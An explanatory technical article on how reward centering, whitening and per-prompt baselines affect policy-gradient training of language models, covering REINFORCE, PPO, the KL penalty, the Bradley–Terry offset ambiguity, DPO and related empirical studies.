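# Reward centering, whitening and per-prompt baselines in reinforcement learning of language models

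## How a reward score becomes a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called its reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more probable. Before this adjustment, training code usually subtracts a mean from the rewards (centering) and often divides the result by a standard deviation (whitening). The mean and standard deviation can come from all the responses in a training batch or only from the responses to one prompt. Some of these choices only reduce random noise in training, while others change the training goal by giving some prompts more weight than others.

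A language model receives a text called the prompt, such as a mathematics question, and writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token at random from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens already generated. The product of these token probabilities is the probability of the whole response, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for prompt $x$, response $y$ and model parameters $\theta$. The model, viewed as this distribution over responses, is called the policy.

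Rewards come from two main sources. A reward model is a neural network trained on human or AI preferences between responses, and its output can be any real number, such as 6.3 or −1. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, for instance, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a response to a mathematics question a reward of 1 if it contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With these 0-or-1 rewards, the average reward on a prompt is the policy's success rate $p$, the probability that it answers the prompt correctly.

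### The gradient for a whole response

The quantity to maximize is the expected reward over prompts and over the responses that the policy generates:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

An optimizer needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in parameter space in which expected reward rises fastest. For a single prompt, the expected reward is a sum over all possible responses,

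$$J_x(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

and only the probabilities in it depend on $\theta$. Differentiating therefore gives $\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Nobody can compute this sum, since the number of possible responses is astronomically large. A piece of calculus makes it tractable. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, and substituting this into the sum turns it back into an average over responses from the policy:

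$$\nabla_\theta J_x = \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\big[\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\;r(x,y)\,\big].$$

To estimate the gradient of the average reward, the training code samples some responses, computes for each one the direction that would make it more probable, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, multiplies that direction by the reward, and averages the results. This is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same reward multiplies every token's contribution. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argues that this suits language models well because the reward arrives only when the response is complete, so it makes sense to treat the whole response as a single action.

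With 0/1 rewards, wrong answers contribute nothing to the raw estimator because their reward is 0. Each correct answer contributes the same gradient as it would in supervised learning, where a model learns to imitate given examples. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe the procedure as supervised learning on correct answers that the model generates itself. This procedure maximizes the success rate averaged over prompts.

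### Subtracting a baseline

Raw REINFORCE is correct on average and very noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward, a number that does not depend on the response being scored. The difference $r(x,y) - b$ is the advantage, and it takes the place of the reward as the multiplier. The subtraction adds the term $-b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to the estimate, and the expected value of that term is zero:

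$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\,[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,] = b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The proof relies on probabilities summing to one. If every response gets an equal push, weighted by how often it occurs, the pushes cancel out.

The baseline may depend on the prompt, on other prompts in the batch, or on other responses that the policy sampled independently for the same prompt, but not on the response it is applied to. If $b$ were the response's own reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. A common but milder violation is to use a plain average over the group (the $G$ responses sampled for one prompt), which includes the response's own reward. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *U-Statistics-Powered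 LLM Reasoning* that this shrinks the expected gradient to $(G-1)/G$ of its true value. If all groups are the same size, this factor is the same for every prompt, so it changes the length of the step but not its direction.

A toy model shows what the subtraction buys. Suppose a policy has one parameter $\theta$ and only two possible responses, A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and B with probability $1-p$. A reward model gives A a score of 11 and B a score of 10, and at the moment $p = 0.8$. The derivative of the log-probability is $1-p = 0.2$ for A and $-p = -0.8$ for B. The true gradient is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times (11-10) = 0.16$, a gentle push toward A. The estimate from a single sampled response depends heavily on the baseline:

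| Baseline | Estimate if A is sampled (80%) | Estimate if B is sampled (20%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20 | −8.00 | 0.16 | 4.08 |
| 10.8 (mean reward) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 10.2 (best possible) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

All three rows have the same average. Without a baseline, though, the noise is about 25 times as large as the signal, and each time the policy generates B, the worse response, the update makes B more likely. The correct average emerges only after many large updates in opposite directions cancel. Subtracting the mean reward cuts the standard deviation by a factor of 17, so the raw estimator would need 289 times as many samples to reach the same precision. The extra noise comes from the ten points that both responses share. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) identifies such a constant offset as often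 a dominant source of variance.

The mean reward is not quite the best baseline. The variance of the estimate for one prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2\big] - \lVert \nabla_\theta J_x \rVert^2,$$

which is a quadratic in $b$, and its minimum lies at an average of the rewards in which responses with larger log-probability gradients count for more. In the toy model that average is 10.2. The two baselines coincide only when reward is uncorrelated with the squared size of the gradient. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, doubt that this holds for language models, since longer responses have larger gradients and length tends to correlate with reward; the mean may then be far from optimal. It remains the usual choice because it is easy to estimate, and it removes the shared offset, which is most of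 the problem in cases like the one above.

Baselines also do not reduce the noise from sampling prompts. A batch contains only some of the training prompts, and different prompts pull the parameters in different directions. In the error formula of Gong and colleagues, this noise shrinks only as the number of prompts in the batch grows.

### PPO and the KL penalty

Generating responses is expensive, so engineers like to take several gradient steps on one batch; Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives one to four as common practice. After the first step the policy in training is no longer the policy that generated the responses. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, corrects for this with the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability under the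 current policy and its probability under the old one. PPO maximizes a stand-in for expected reward, called a surrogate objective, which averages over tokens the quantity

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. At the first step every ratio is 1 and the update is the ordinary policy gradient. Later, once a token with positive advantage has become more than $1+\epsilon$ times as probable as before, the clipped expression goes flat and that token stops contributing; the same happens to a token with negative advantage whose ratio has fallen below $1-\epsilon$. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.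 Language models seem to need it less when they start from a well-trained policy. In their preference-training runs Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and switching it off made no meaningful difference.

PPO usually takes its baseline from a learned value function, a second network that predicts at every token the reward still to come. The invariance proof also applies at each token, because the prediction depends only on the prompt and earlier tokens. Many implementations also replace part of the observed reward with these predictions, which lowers variance but introduces bias. Ahmadian and colleagues varied the extent of this replacement in models based on Llama-7B and found that the reward fell steadily the more PPO relied on the predictions. The value network also needs its own memory and training, which is partly why batch or group averages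 are attractive as baselines.

A second common ingredient is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The objective for a prompt becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. Code can subtract the penalty from the reward of each response or add it to the loss as a separate term. Its purpose is to keep the policy among responses like those the reward model learned from, where its scores are reliable; without it, Ahmadian and colleagues warn, the model's text loses coherence. An automatic check for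 correct answers does not go stale in this way, and Liu and colleagues accordingly set $\beta$ to zero. Lambert reports that many training setups for reasoning models now switch the penalty off.

### Shifts and scales

The baseline proof shows that subtracting a number from the reward does not change the expected gradient, as long as the number does not depend on the response. The number can be the same for the whole batch or different for each prompt. The choice affects how noisy the gradient estimates are, but not what the model is learning to do.

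This guarantee can fail when the code clips the probability ratios, because the proof requires the pushes on all responses to cancel exactly and clipping disturbs the cancellation. Han and Hu show that with truncated or clipped ratios, adding a constant to every reward changes the expected update unless the code removes the constant by subtracting the group's own mean. Subtracting that mean is a sufficient correction when the ratios are for whole responses, but a bias generally remains when the code clips ratios for single tokens, as some current training code does. This problem disappears when the current policy and the sampling policy agree, so it matters most when training code reuses responses for many steps or when the responses come from an outdated copy of the model.

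Multiplying every advantage in training by the same factor $c$ changes the gradient from $\nabla J$ to $c\,\nabla J$. Plain gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$ then takes the same steps as it would without the scaling at learning rate $c\eta$. Adam, the optimizer used in most language-model training, largely removes this effect because it divides each step by a running measure of the gradient's size.

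The exception is the KL penalty, whose weight relative to the reward can change. If the code scales the reward by $c$ but not the penalty, the objective is $c\,r - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which equals $c\,\big(r - (\beta/c)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big)$. Dividing rewards by 3 with $\beta = 0.05$ therefore has the same optimum as keeping the raw rewards and setting $\beta = 0.15$, so the model stays closer to its reference. If the code subtracts the penalty from the reward before scaling, both are scaled by the same factor and their balance doesn't change.

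A factor $c(x)$ that differs from prompt to prompt changes the relative weight of prompts in the expected gradient, which becomes $\mathbb{E}_x[\,c(x)\,\nabla_\theta J_x\,]$. Giving a prompt a factor of 2 has the same expected effect as putting it in the training set twice. Changing the learning rate cannot undo this, because the learning rate scales the gradients of all prompts equally.

The factor that scales a prompt's update often also depends on how well the policy currently does on that prompt, so the prompt weights change during training. For 0/1 rewards, Davis and Recht describe this as a change of objective. Under a broad family of advantage formulas, the expected update is the gradient of a function $h(p)$ of the success rate $p$, averaged over prompts. Raw REINFORCE corresponds to $h(p) = p$, while a formula that rescales each prompt by its own statistics corresponds to a curved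 $h$. The slope of $h$ at $p$ is the weight of a prompt with that success rate.

These weights matter when improving on one prompt makes the model worse on another, or when training stops before the model has mastered every prompt. This is normal for a language model with a fixed training budget. With a single prompt, the weights don't change the best policy, which is the same for every increasing $h$. Davis and Recht point out that the same is true of many prompts if the model is flexible enough to answer all of them perfectly, although the route to that policy may differ.

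### Two prompts with four responses each

For example, suppose a batch contains two prompts with four responses each, all scored by a reward model. The scores for prompt 1 are 7, 7, 5 and 5, with mean 6 and standard deviation 1. The scores for prompt 2 are 5, 5, −1 and −1, with mean 2 and standard deviation 3. Over all eight responses, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3.

| Prompt | Reward | Advantage from batch statistics, (reward − 4) / 3 | Advantage from the per-prompt mean |
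|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | +1.00 | +1 |
| 1 | 7 | +1.00 | +1 |
| 1 | 5 | +0.33 | −1 |
| 1 | 5 | +0.33 | −1 |
| 2 | 5 | +0.33 | +3 |
| 2 | 5 | +0.33 | +3 |
| 2 | −1 | −1.67 | −3 |
| 2 | −1 | −1.67 | −3 |

Under batch statistics, all four responses to prompt 1 have positive advantages, so the update pushes toward making all of them more likely, including the two that scored worse than the others. Each of these advantages is a shared offset of +0.67, plus 0.33 for a better response or minus 0.33 for a worse one. The offset is therefore twice as large as the part that distinguishes better responses from worse ones. For prompt 2, the offset is −0.67 and the informative part is ±1. *BASIS* (2026) argues more generally that a baseline shared by the whole batch may be a poor approximation to the value of any particular prompt.

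The offsets only shift the advantages, so their effect averages out over many batches. Without them, the batch-standardized advantages are one third of the per-prompt advantages for both prompts. If the divisor stayed at 3 throughout training, the two columns would give expected gradients in the same direction but differ in noise and step size. Another reason to remove the offsets is that they may be meaningless. A reward model trained on pairwise preferences learns only how responses to the same prompt compare, so the gap between the averages of 6 and 2 may not reflect a difference in quality.

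Subtracting each prompt's own mean gets the signs right within each prompt. Prompt 2's advantages are then three times as large as prompt 1's, because the reward model's scores for prompt 2 are three times as far apart. This imbalance is part of the original objective, in which a gain of six points counts for more than a gain of two.

Batch whitening and per-prompt baselines also differ when rewards are verifiable. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the policy gets three of four responses right on an easy question and one of four right on a hard one. Whitening with the batch mean and standard deviation (both 0.5) gives every correct answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the question. Subtracting each question's mean instead gives the one correct answer on the hard question +0.75 and each correct answer on the easy one +0.25, because credit then depends on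 how far an answer's reward exceeds the policy's average on that question.

The names of methods are an unreliable guide to what they do to rewards. *Part I* (2025), an empirical comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, uses the term "group-level normalization" for both GRPO (group relative policy optimization) and RLOO, although RLOO only subtracts a mean. Most methods follow one of three practices. The first is to standardize over the batch, as the REINFORCE variant REINFORCE++ does, by subtracting the mean of all rewards in the batch and dividing by their standard deviation. The second is to subtract only a per-prompt baseline, which centers each prompt's rewards without standardizing their scale. RLOO does this, using the mean reward of the other responses in the group as the baseline. The third, used in GRPO, is to also divide by the per-prompt standard deviation. This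 gives every prompt's advantages a standard deviation of 1, which would turn all eight advantages in the table into +1 or −1.

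## The per-prompt offset that preference training leaves undetermined

Annotators who produce preference data usually compare two responses to the same prompt rather than responses to different prompts. Their choices therefore don't determine a reward model's average score for each prompt.

### Two reward functions with the same loss

Most reward models learn from such comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ as

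$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%. Training looks for the reward function that makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, so it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

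where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected. Now add a number $C(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$. This number, the per-prompt offset, can differ between prompts but is the same for all responses to one prompt. The gap between the two scores becomes

$$\big[r(x,y_w) + C(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l) + C(x)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l),$$

so the loss is exactly what it was before. Scores of 7 and 5 predict the same 88% preference as scores of 107 and 105, or of −3 and −5. More data of the same kind cannot settle the matter, since the offset cancels in every new pair too. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes this as a proposition, with the consequence that a reward model's zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. Rankings of three or more responses don't help either. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference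 Optimization*, point out that the same ambiguity affects the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings.

Comparisons across prompts would constrain the offset. If an annotator compares a response to prompt $x_1$ with a response to prompt $x_2$, the offsets change the score gap by $C(x_1) - C(x_2)$, so the loss depends on them. With enough such comparisons, only one constant shared by all prompts would remain free. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) recommends cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason. Random responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than random responses to the same prompt, and large differences are easier to label correctly. In an example with normally distributed quality, a fourfold increase in the variance raises the share of correct labels from about 67% to 78%.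 The argument assumes that people can place all responses on a common scale of quality, which is hard when one response is a poem and the other a proof.

### The best policy stays the same

The offset would matter a great deal if it changed which policy is best, but it does not. For the KL-penalized objective, Rafailov and colleagues give the optimal policy as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

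The optimal policy reweights the reference model in favor of high-reward responses, and the normalizer $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*).$$

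The first term on the right does not depend on the policy $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Adding $C(x)$ to the rewards multiplies every weight $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and the normalizer by the same factor $e^{C(x)/\beta}$, which cancels. If $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives equal probability to two responses with scores of 7 and 5, the optimal policy gives them 88% and 12%. With scores of 107 and 105, both weights and their sum are $e^{100}$ times larger, so the probabilities stay at 88% and 12%. Only the maximum value of the objective changes, by $C(x)$.

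In direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues use this freedom to choose, for each prompt, the offset that makes $Z(x) = 1$, which turns the reward into $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. They can then fit the policy directly to preference pairs, without a separate reward model or a baseline.

### How the offset disturbs training

The offset does not change the best policy, but it adds noise to the gradient estimates if no baseline removes it. Rafailov and colleagues warn that this can make learning unstable.

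Subtracting a batch mean removes only the average offset, because the batch mixes many prompts. Take the two prompts from the previous section, with scores of 7, 7, 5, 5 and 5, 5, −1, −1, and add 30 to every score for the first. No preference data could rule out that change. The batch mean rises from 4 to 19 and the standard deviation from 3 to about 17. After standardization, the better and worse responses to the first prompt have advantages of +1.05 and +0.93, and those to the second have −0.82 and −1.17. Training then pushes the policy toward all its responses to the first prompt and away from all its responses to the second. Dividing by the larger standard deviation also shrinks the gap between better and worse responses to the first prompt from 0.67 to 0.12.

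PPO's learned value function can in principle absorb the offset, since it predicts reward separately for each prompt. But it has to learn the offset first. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, turned this into a theorem. They call two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ equivalent if there is a function $\delta$ of the prompt alone such that

$$r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = \delta(x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y.$$

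An algorithm is invariant if, for a fixed set of prompts and responses, equivalent reward functions always lead to identical policy updates. Wu and colleagues prove that DPO is invariant and that PPO is not, even when the value function is initialized the same way.

The simplest case is a response of one token, whose advantage is $r(x,y) - V(x)$, where $V(x)$ is the predicted reward. If the rewards rise by $C(x)$ and $V$ starts from the same values as before, every advantage rises by $C(x)$. The updates would agree only if the starting predictions had risen by $C(x)$ as well. For longer responses, PPO commonly uses generalized advantage estimation, a rule that blends observed rewards with value predictions. The reward model's score arrives at the last token, and the offset changes the advantage of a token with $k$ tokens still to follow by

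$$(\gamma\lambda)^k\, C(x),$$

where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are settings between 0 and 1 that control how far credit for the final reward spreads back through the response.

When $\gamma\lambda = 1$, every token in the response gets the same shift, and the only harm is extra noise. When $\gamma\lambda$ is below 1, the formula implies that the offset also causes bias. The shift then depends on how many tokens follow, which depends on what the policy writes next, so it is no longer a valid baseline. At $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$, a token that ends the response gets the full offset, while a token followed by 20 more gets 36% of it. A positive offset therefore favors stopping early and a negative one favors continuing, until the value function adjusts.

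The theorem compares updates from the same initialization, so it does not show that PPO ends up with a different policy. A value function that learned $C(x)$ exactly would remove the problem, so the harm in practice depends on how quickly and accurately the value function learns $C(x)$.

An experiment by Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, suggests that much of the variation in average reward between prompts can be predicted from their text. They sampled 32 responses from each of five open language models to 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding. They scored the responses with reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, and averaged each reward model's scores for each prompt and language model. They fitted a linear model on half of the prompts to predict the average score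 from only the prompt's embedding (a list of numbers representing its text), and tested it on the other half. For one reward model, from the OpenAssistant project, the linear model explained 46% to 59% of the variance in average scores, depending on the language model, but only 19% to 34% within mathematics.

The Bradley–Terry loss does not guarantee such regularity. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that reward models end up with a single scale because their training data contain many prompts with only a few responses each. The average score also reflects how well the language model answers a prompt, so the experiment does not measure the offset alone. Still, a value network is far more flexible than a linear predictor, so it should be able to learn much of the average score. Whatever it fails to learn remains in the advantages.

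Wu and colleagues' P3O algorithm avoids the issue by sampling two responses per prompt and using only the difference between their rewards. The offset cancels exactly, as it does whenever the baseline is a mean over responses to the same prompt. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's in 57% of comparisons. This is stronger evidence for P3O as a whole than for invariance to the offset, because P3O also drops the value function and treats each response as a single action.

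### Fixing the offset in the reward model

One remedy is to choose an offset while training the reward model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, needed this for ensembles, in which several reward models score the same response and a rule such as the median or the minimum combines their scores. Suppose three models have offsets of −50, 0 and +50 on some prompt. The median is then always the score of the middle model, whatever the other two make of the response. To give the models a common zero, Eisenstein and colleagues add a penalty on the squared sum of each pair's scores. Written as a loss to minimize, the objective is

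$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(r) = \mathcal{L}(r) + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2\big],$$

with a small positive $\eta$. For a prompt with one pair of scores $a$ and $b$, an offset $C$ changes the sum to $a + b + 2C$, so the penalty vanishes at $C = -(a+b)/2$. Scores of 7 and 5 become +1 and −1, and so do scores of 107 and 105. The gap of 2 remains, and with it the predicted preference. Because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't depend on the offset at all, even a small $\eta$ is enough to determine it.

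The penalty puts the zero at the midpoint of the responses in the preference data, but a policy gradient ideally needs it near the average of the current policy's responses. The gap between these two points grows as the policy improves, and on new prompts the reward model has to generalize where it places zero. The penalty therefore keeps offsets small but does not replace a baseline. It also gives every pair a midpoint of zero, even if both responses are excellent or both are poor. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on labels for individual responses, such as toxicity ratings, don't have this ambiguity because each label refers to a fixed scale.

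### Subtracting the scores of reference responses

The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and corrects its scores when they are used. For each prompt, the training code scores $k$ reference responses $y_1^{\text{ref}}, \dots, y_k^{\text{ref}}$ and replaces the reward with

$$r(x,y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x, y_j^{\text{ref}}).$$

Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt cancels any offset $C(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues report that earlier work subtracted the score of a single human-written response, which they interpret as a rough estimate of the normalizing term $\beta \log Z(x)$.

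Training code needs a reference score when it passes rewards through a nonlinear function, because the per-prompt offset then changes the optimal policy. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses the logarithm of the sigmoid, which flattens out at high rewards, so training focuses more on improving poor responses than on improving those that are already good. Two responses with rewards of 1 and −1 differ by 1.0 after this transformation. Adding an offset of 10 to both rewards reduces the difference to about 0.0001, so the prompt has almost no effect on training. The paper therefore subtracts a reference score before transforming the reward. For harmlessness, the reference is the score of a stock refusal. For helpfulness, it is an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores among 64 responses from the model before reinforcement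 learning.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, tested the subtraction with ordinary PPO. Their policies and reward models started from Llama 7B, an open model of the time. Before reinforcement learning they sampled up to five responses per prompt from the fine-tuned starting model and stored the average score, which they then subtracted from the reward throughout training. GPT-4 compared the final responses with those of standard PPO, and three people decided the cases in which it declared a tie or changed its verdict when the two responses swapped places. The main results, with five reference responses, were:

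| Test set | Contrastive reward wins | Standard PPO wins |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 32.4% | 14.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.0% | 35.0% |
| Summaries | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Safety | 36.7% | 30.6% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The subtraction did better in all four rows, but the numbers are uncertain. A second table by Shen and colleagues gives different figures for helpfulness, 48.0% and 29.5%, and the published win, tie and loss rates for summaries add up to 103%. The first three rows rest on about 100 prompts each, so the margin of error on the difference between wins and losses is at least 13 percentage points. The results also varied with the judge. On the dialogue data behind the first two rows, one independent reward model scored the contrastive version higher in 54.4% of cases and another did so in 77.2%.

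Shen and colleagues also changed how they scaled the rewards, so the subtraction may not account for the whole gain. Among other explanations, they suggest that the method penalizes uncertain rewards and gives less weight to difficult prompts. Their theorem, however, is about the average size of the contrastive reward, which is not the same as a prompt's weight in the gradient. The stored mean is one fixed number per prompt, so by the baseline proof, subtracting it leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. A real improvement would have to come from less noise, an easier task for the value function, or side effects of clipping and scaling.

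A single reference response may happen to be unusually good or bad, and subtracting its score then replaces the old offset with a new random one. The results for different numbers of reference responses fit this explanation. According to the first of the two independent reward models, the win rate against PPO on the dialogue data was 49.2% with one reference response, 52.4% with three and 54.4% with five. A stored mean also goes out of date. As the policy improves, its responses score further above the starting model's, and a shared positive offset returns. A mean over the policy's current responses does not have this problem.

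### When the offset carries information

The Bradley–Terry loss leaves the offset free, but a trained network still produces one for each prompt, and it may be meaningful. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested whether this offset helps to identify good responses. They used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with four responses per prompt and human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4. They scored all 1,512 responses with six open reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores and computed their average human rating. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the mean score of twelve reference responses to the same prompt from two small language models.

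Random selection would have given an average rating of 2.83. Selecting by raw score gave averages between 3.20 and 3.33. Subtracting the reference means lowered these averages by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six models, although it did not change the rankings within any prompt. It replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses with lower-rated ones. With two closed models as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, the average fell by 0.10 and 0.22 points.

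The three reward models trained on pairwise preferences lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, and the three trained on ratings lost 0.07 to 0.15. Pairwise training therefore did not produce random offsets, even though its loss function allows them. In a further check, the models scored one half of each prompt's responses and humans rated the other half. Across prompts, the models' average scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.22 to 0.31, compared with 0.38 between human ratings of the two halves.

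Yet much of the variation in scores between prompts does not reflect human judgment. In HelpSteer2, a later dataset, average ratings are almost the same across prompts, but differences between prompts still accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores. An offset thus seems to contain some information about quality and much that is arbitrary. Subtracting the mean score of reference responses removes both.

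Centering can make selection across prompts worse even if it helps in reinforcement learning, because selection and policy gradients use the scores differently. Suppose the responses to one prompt score 7, 7, 5, 5, those to another score 5, 5, −1, −1, and only two responses can be kept. Selecting by raw score keeps the two 7s. Subtracting each prompt's mean changes the scores to 1, 1, −1, −1 and 3, 3, −3, −3, so the second prompt's two 5s are kept instead. If the first prompt's responses really are better, centering has made the selection worse.

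Policy-gradient training doesn't require comparing responses to different prompts. The training set determines which prompts the policy sees, and for each prompt the policy can only shift probability from some responses to others. Knowing that all responses to a prompt are good doesn't show which ones should become more likely. Even a perfectly accurate offset therefore adds noise to the gradient unless a baseline removes it. The same reward model can reasonably supply raw scores for filtering a dataset and centered scores for reinforcement learning.

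Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a similar division when they trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings. They trained one version to match each prompt's average rating as well as the differences between its responses, and another to match only the differences. At 1.7 billion parameters, the first version selected responses rated 0.12 points higher across prompts. The second was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt, ordering 76.1% of pairs correctly against 75.3% for the first. A policy gradient with a per-prompt baseline relies on this within-prompt ranking.

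It is still unclear whether better selection also produces a better language model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a pool of preference data once by raw scores and once by centered scores, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each set with DPO. Both trained models won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the model before DPO, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal a difference between the two filters.

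## Standardizing rewards over the whole batch

Batch standardization gives a response with reward $r_i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all rewards in the batch and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The main benefit of batch standardization is a steady update size. The advantages in every batch have a mean square of 1 whatever units the reward model uses, so an engineer can switch reward models without retuning the learning rate. Adam only partly achieves this, because its running measure of gradient size covers many past steps, so a batch with unusually large rewards still causes an unusually large step. Batch standardization also preserves the relative weights of prompts, because it divides every prompt's rewards by the same number.

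Both benefits depend on a large batch. For normally distributed rewards, the standard deviation estimated from $N$ responses is typically off by a fraction $1/\sqrt{2N}$, which is about 2% for 1,024 responses and 12% for 32. In a small batch, a prompt's weight therefore depends noticeably on which other prompts are in the batch. Large batches are central to the argument in *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) because with 1,024 or more responses, the mean and standard deviation are nearly constant, and dividing by a constant only rescales the gradient.

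They also list robustness to outliers as a benefit, but this is only partly true. Suppose 1,023 rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and one faulty score lies 100 points above their mean. The standard deviation of the batch rises to 3.3, which reduces the outlier's advantage from 100 to about 30 but also shrinks the other advantages to less than a third of their normal size for that step.

### Fixed and running statistics

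The mean and standard deviation can also be computed before reinforcement learning begins, rather than from the current batch. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) did this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, shifting and scaling the reward model so that responses from the initial language model had a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1. A score of 2 then always meant two standard deviations above the initial model's average. They needed a fixed scale because in some experiments they retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, each time starting its last layer from random values, which could have changed the units.

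Later work at OpenAI fixed only the mean of the rewards. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and shifted the reward model so that the human-written reference summaries scored 0 on average. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of all sizes, and shifted it so that demonstrations written by its labelers scored 0 on average.

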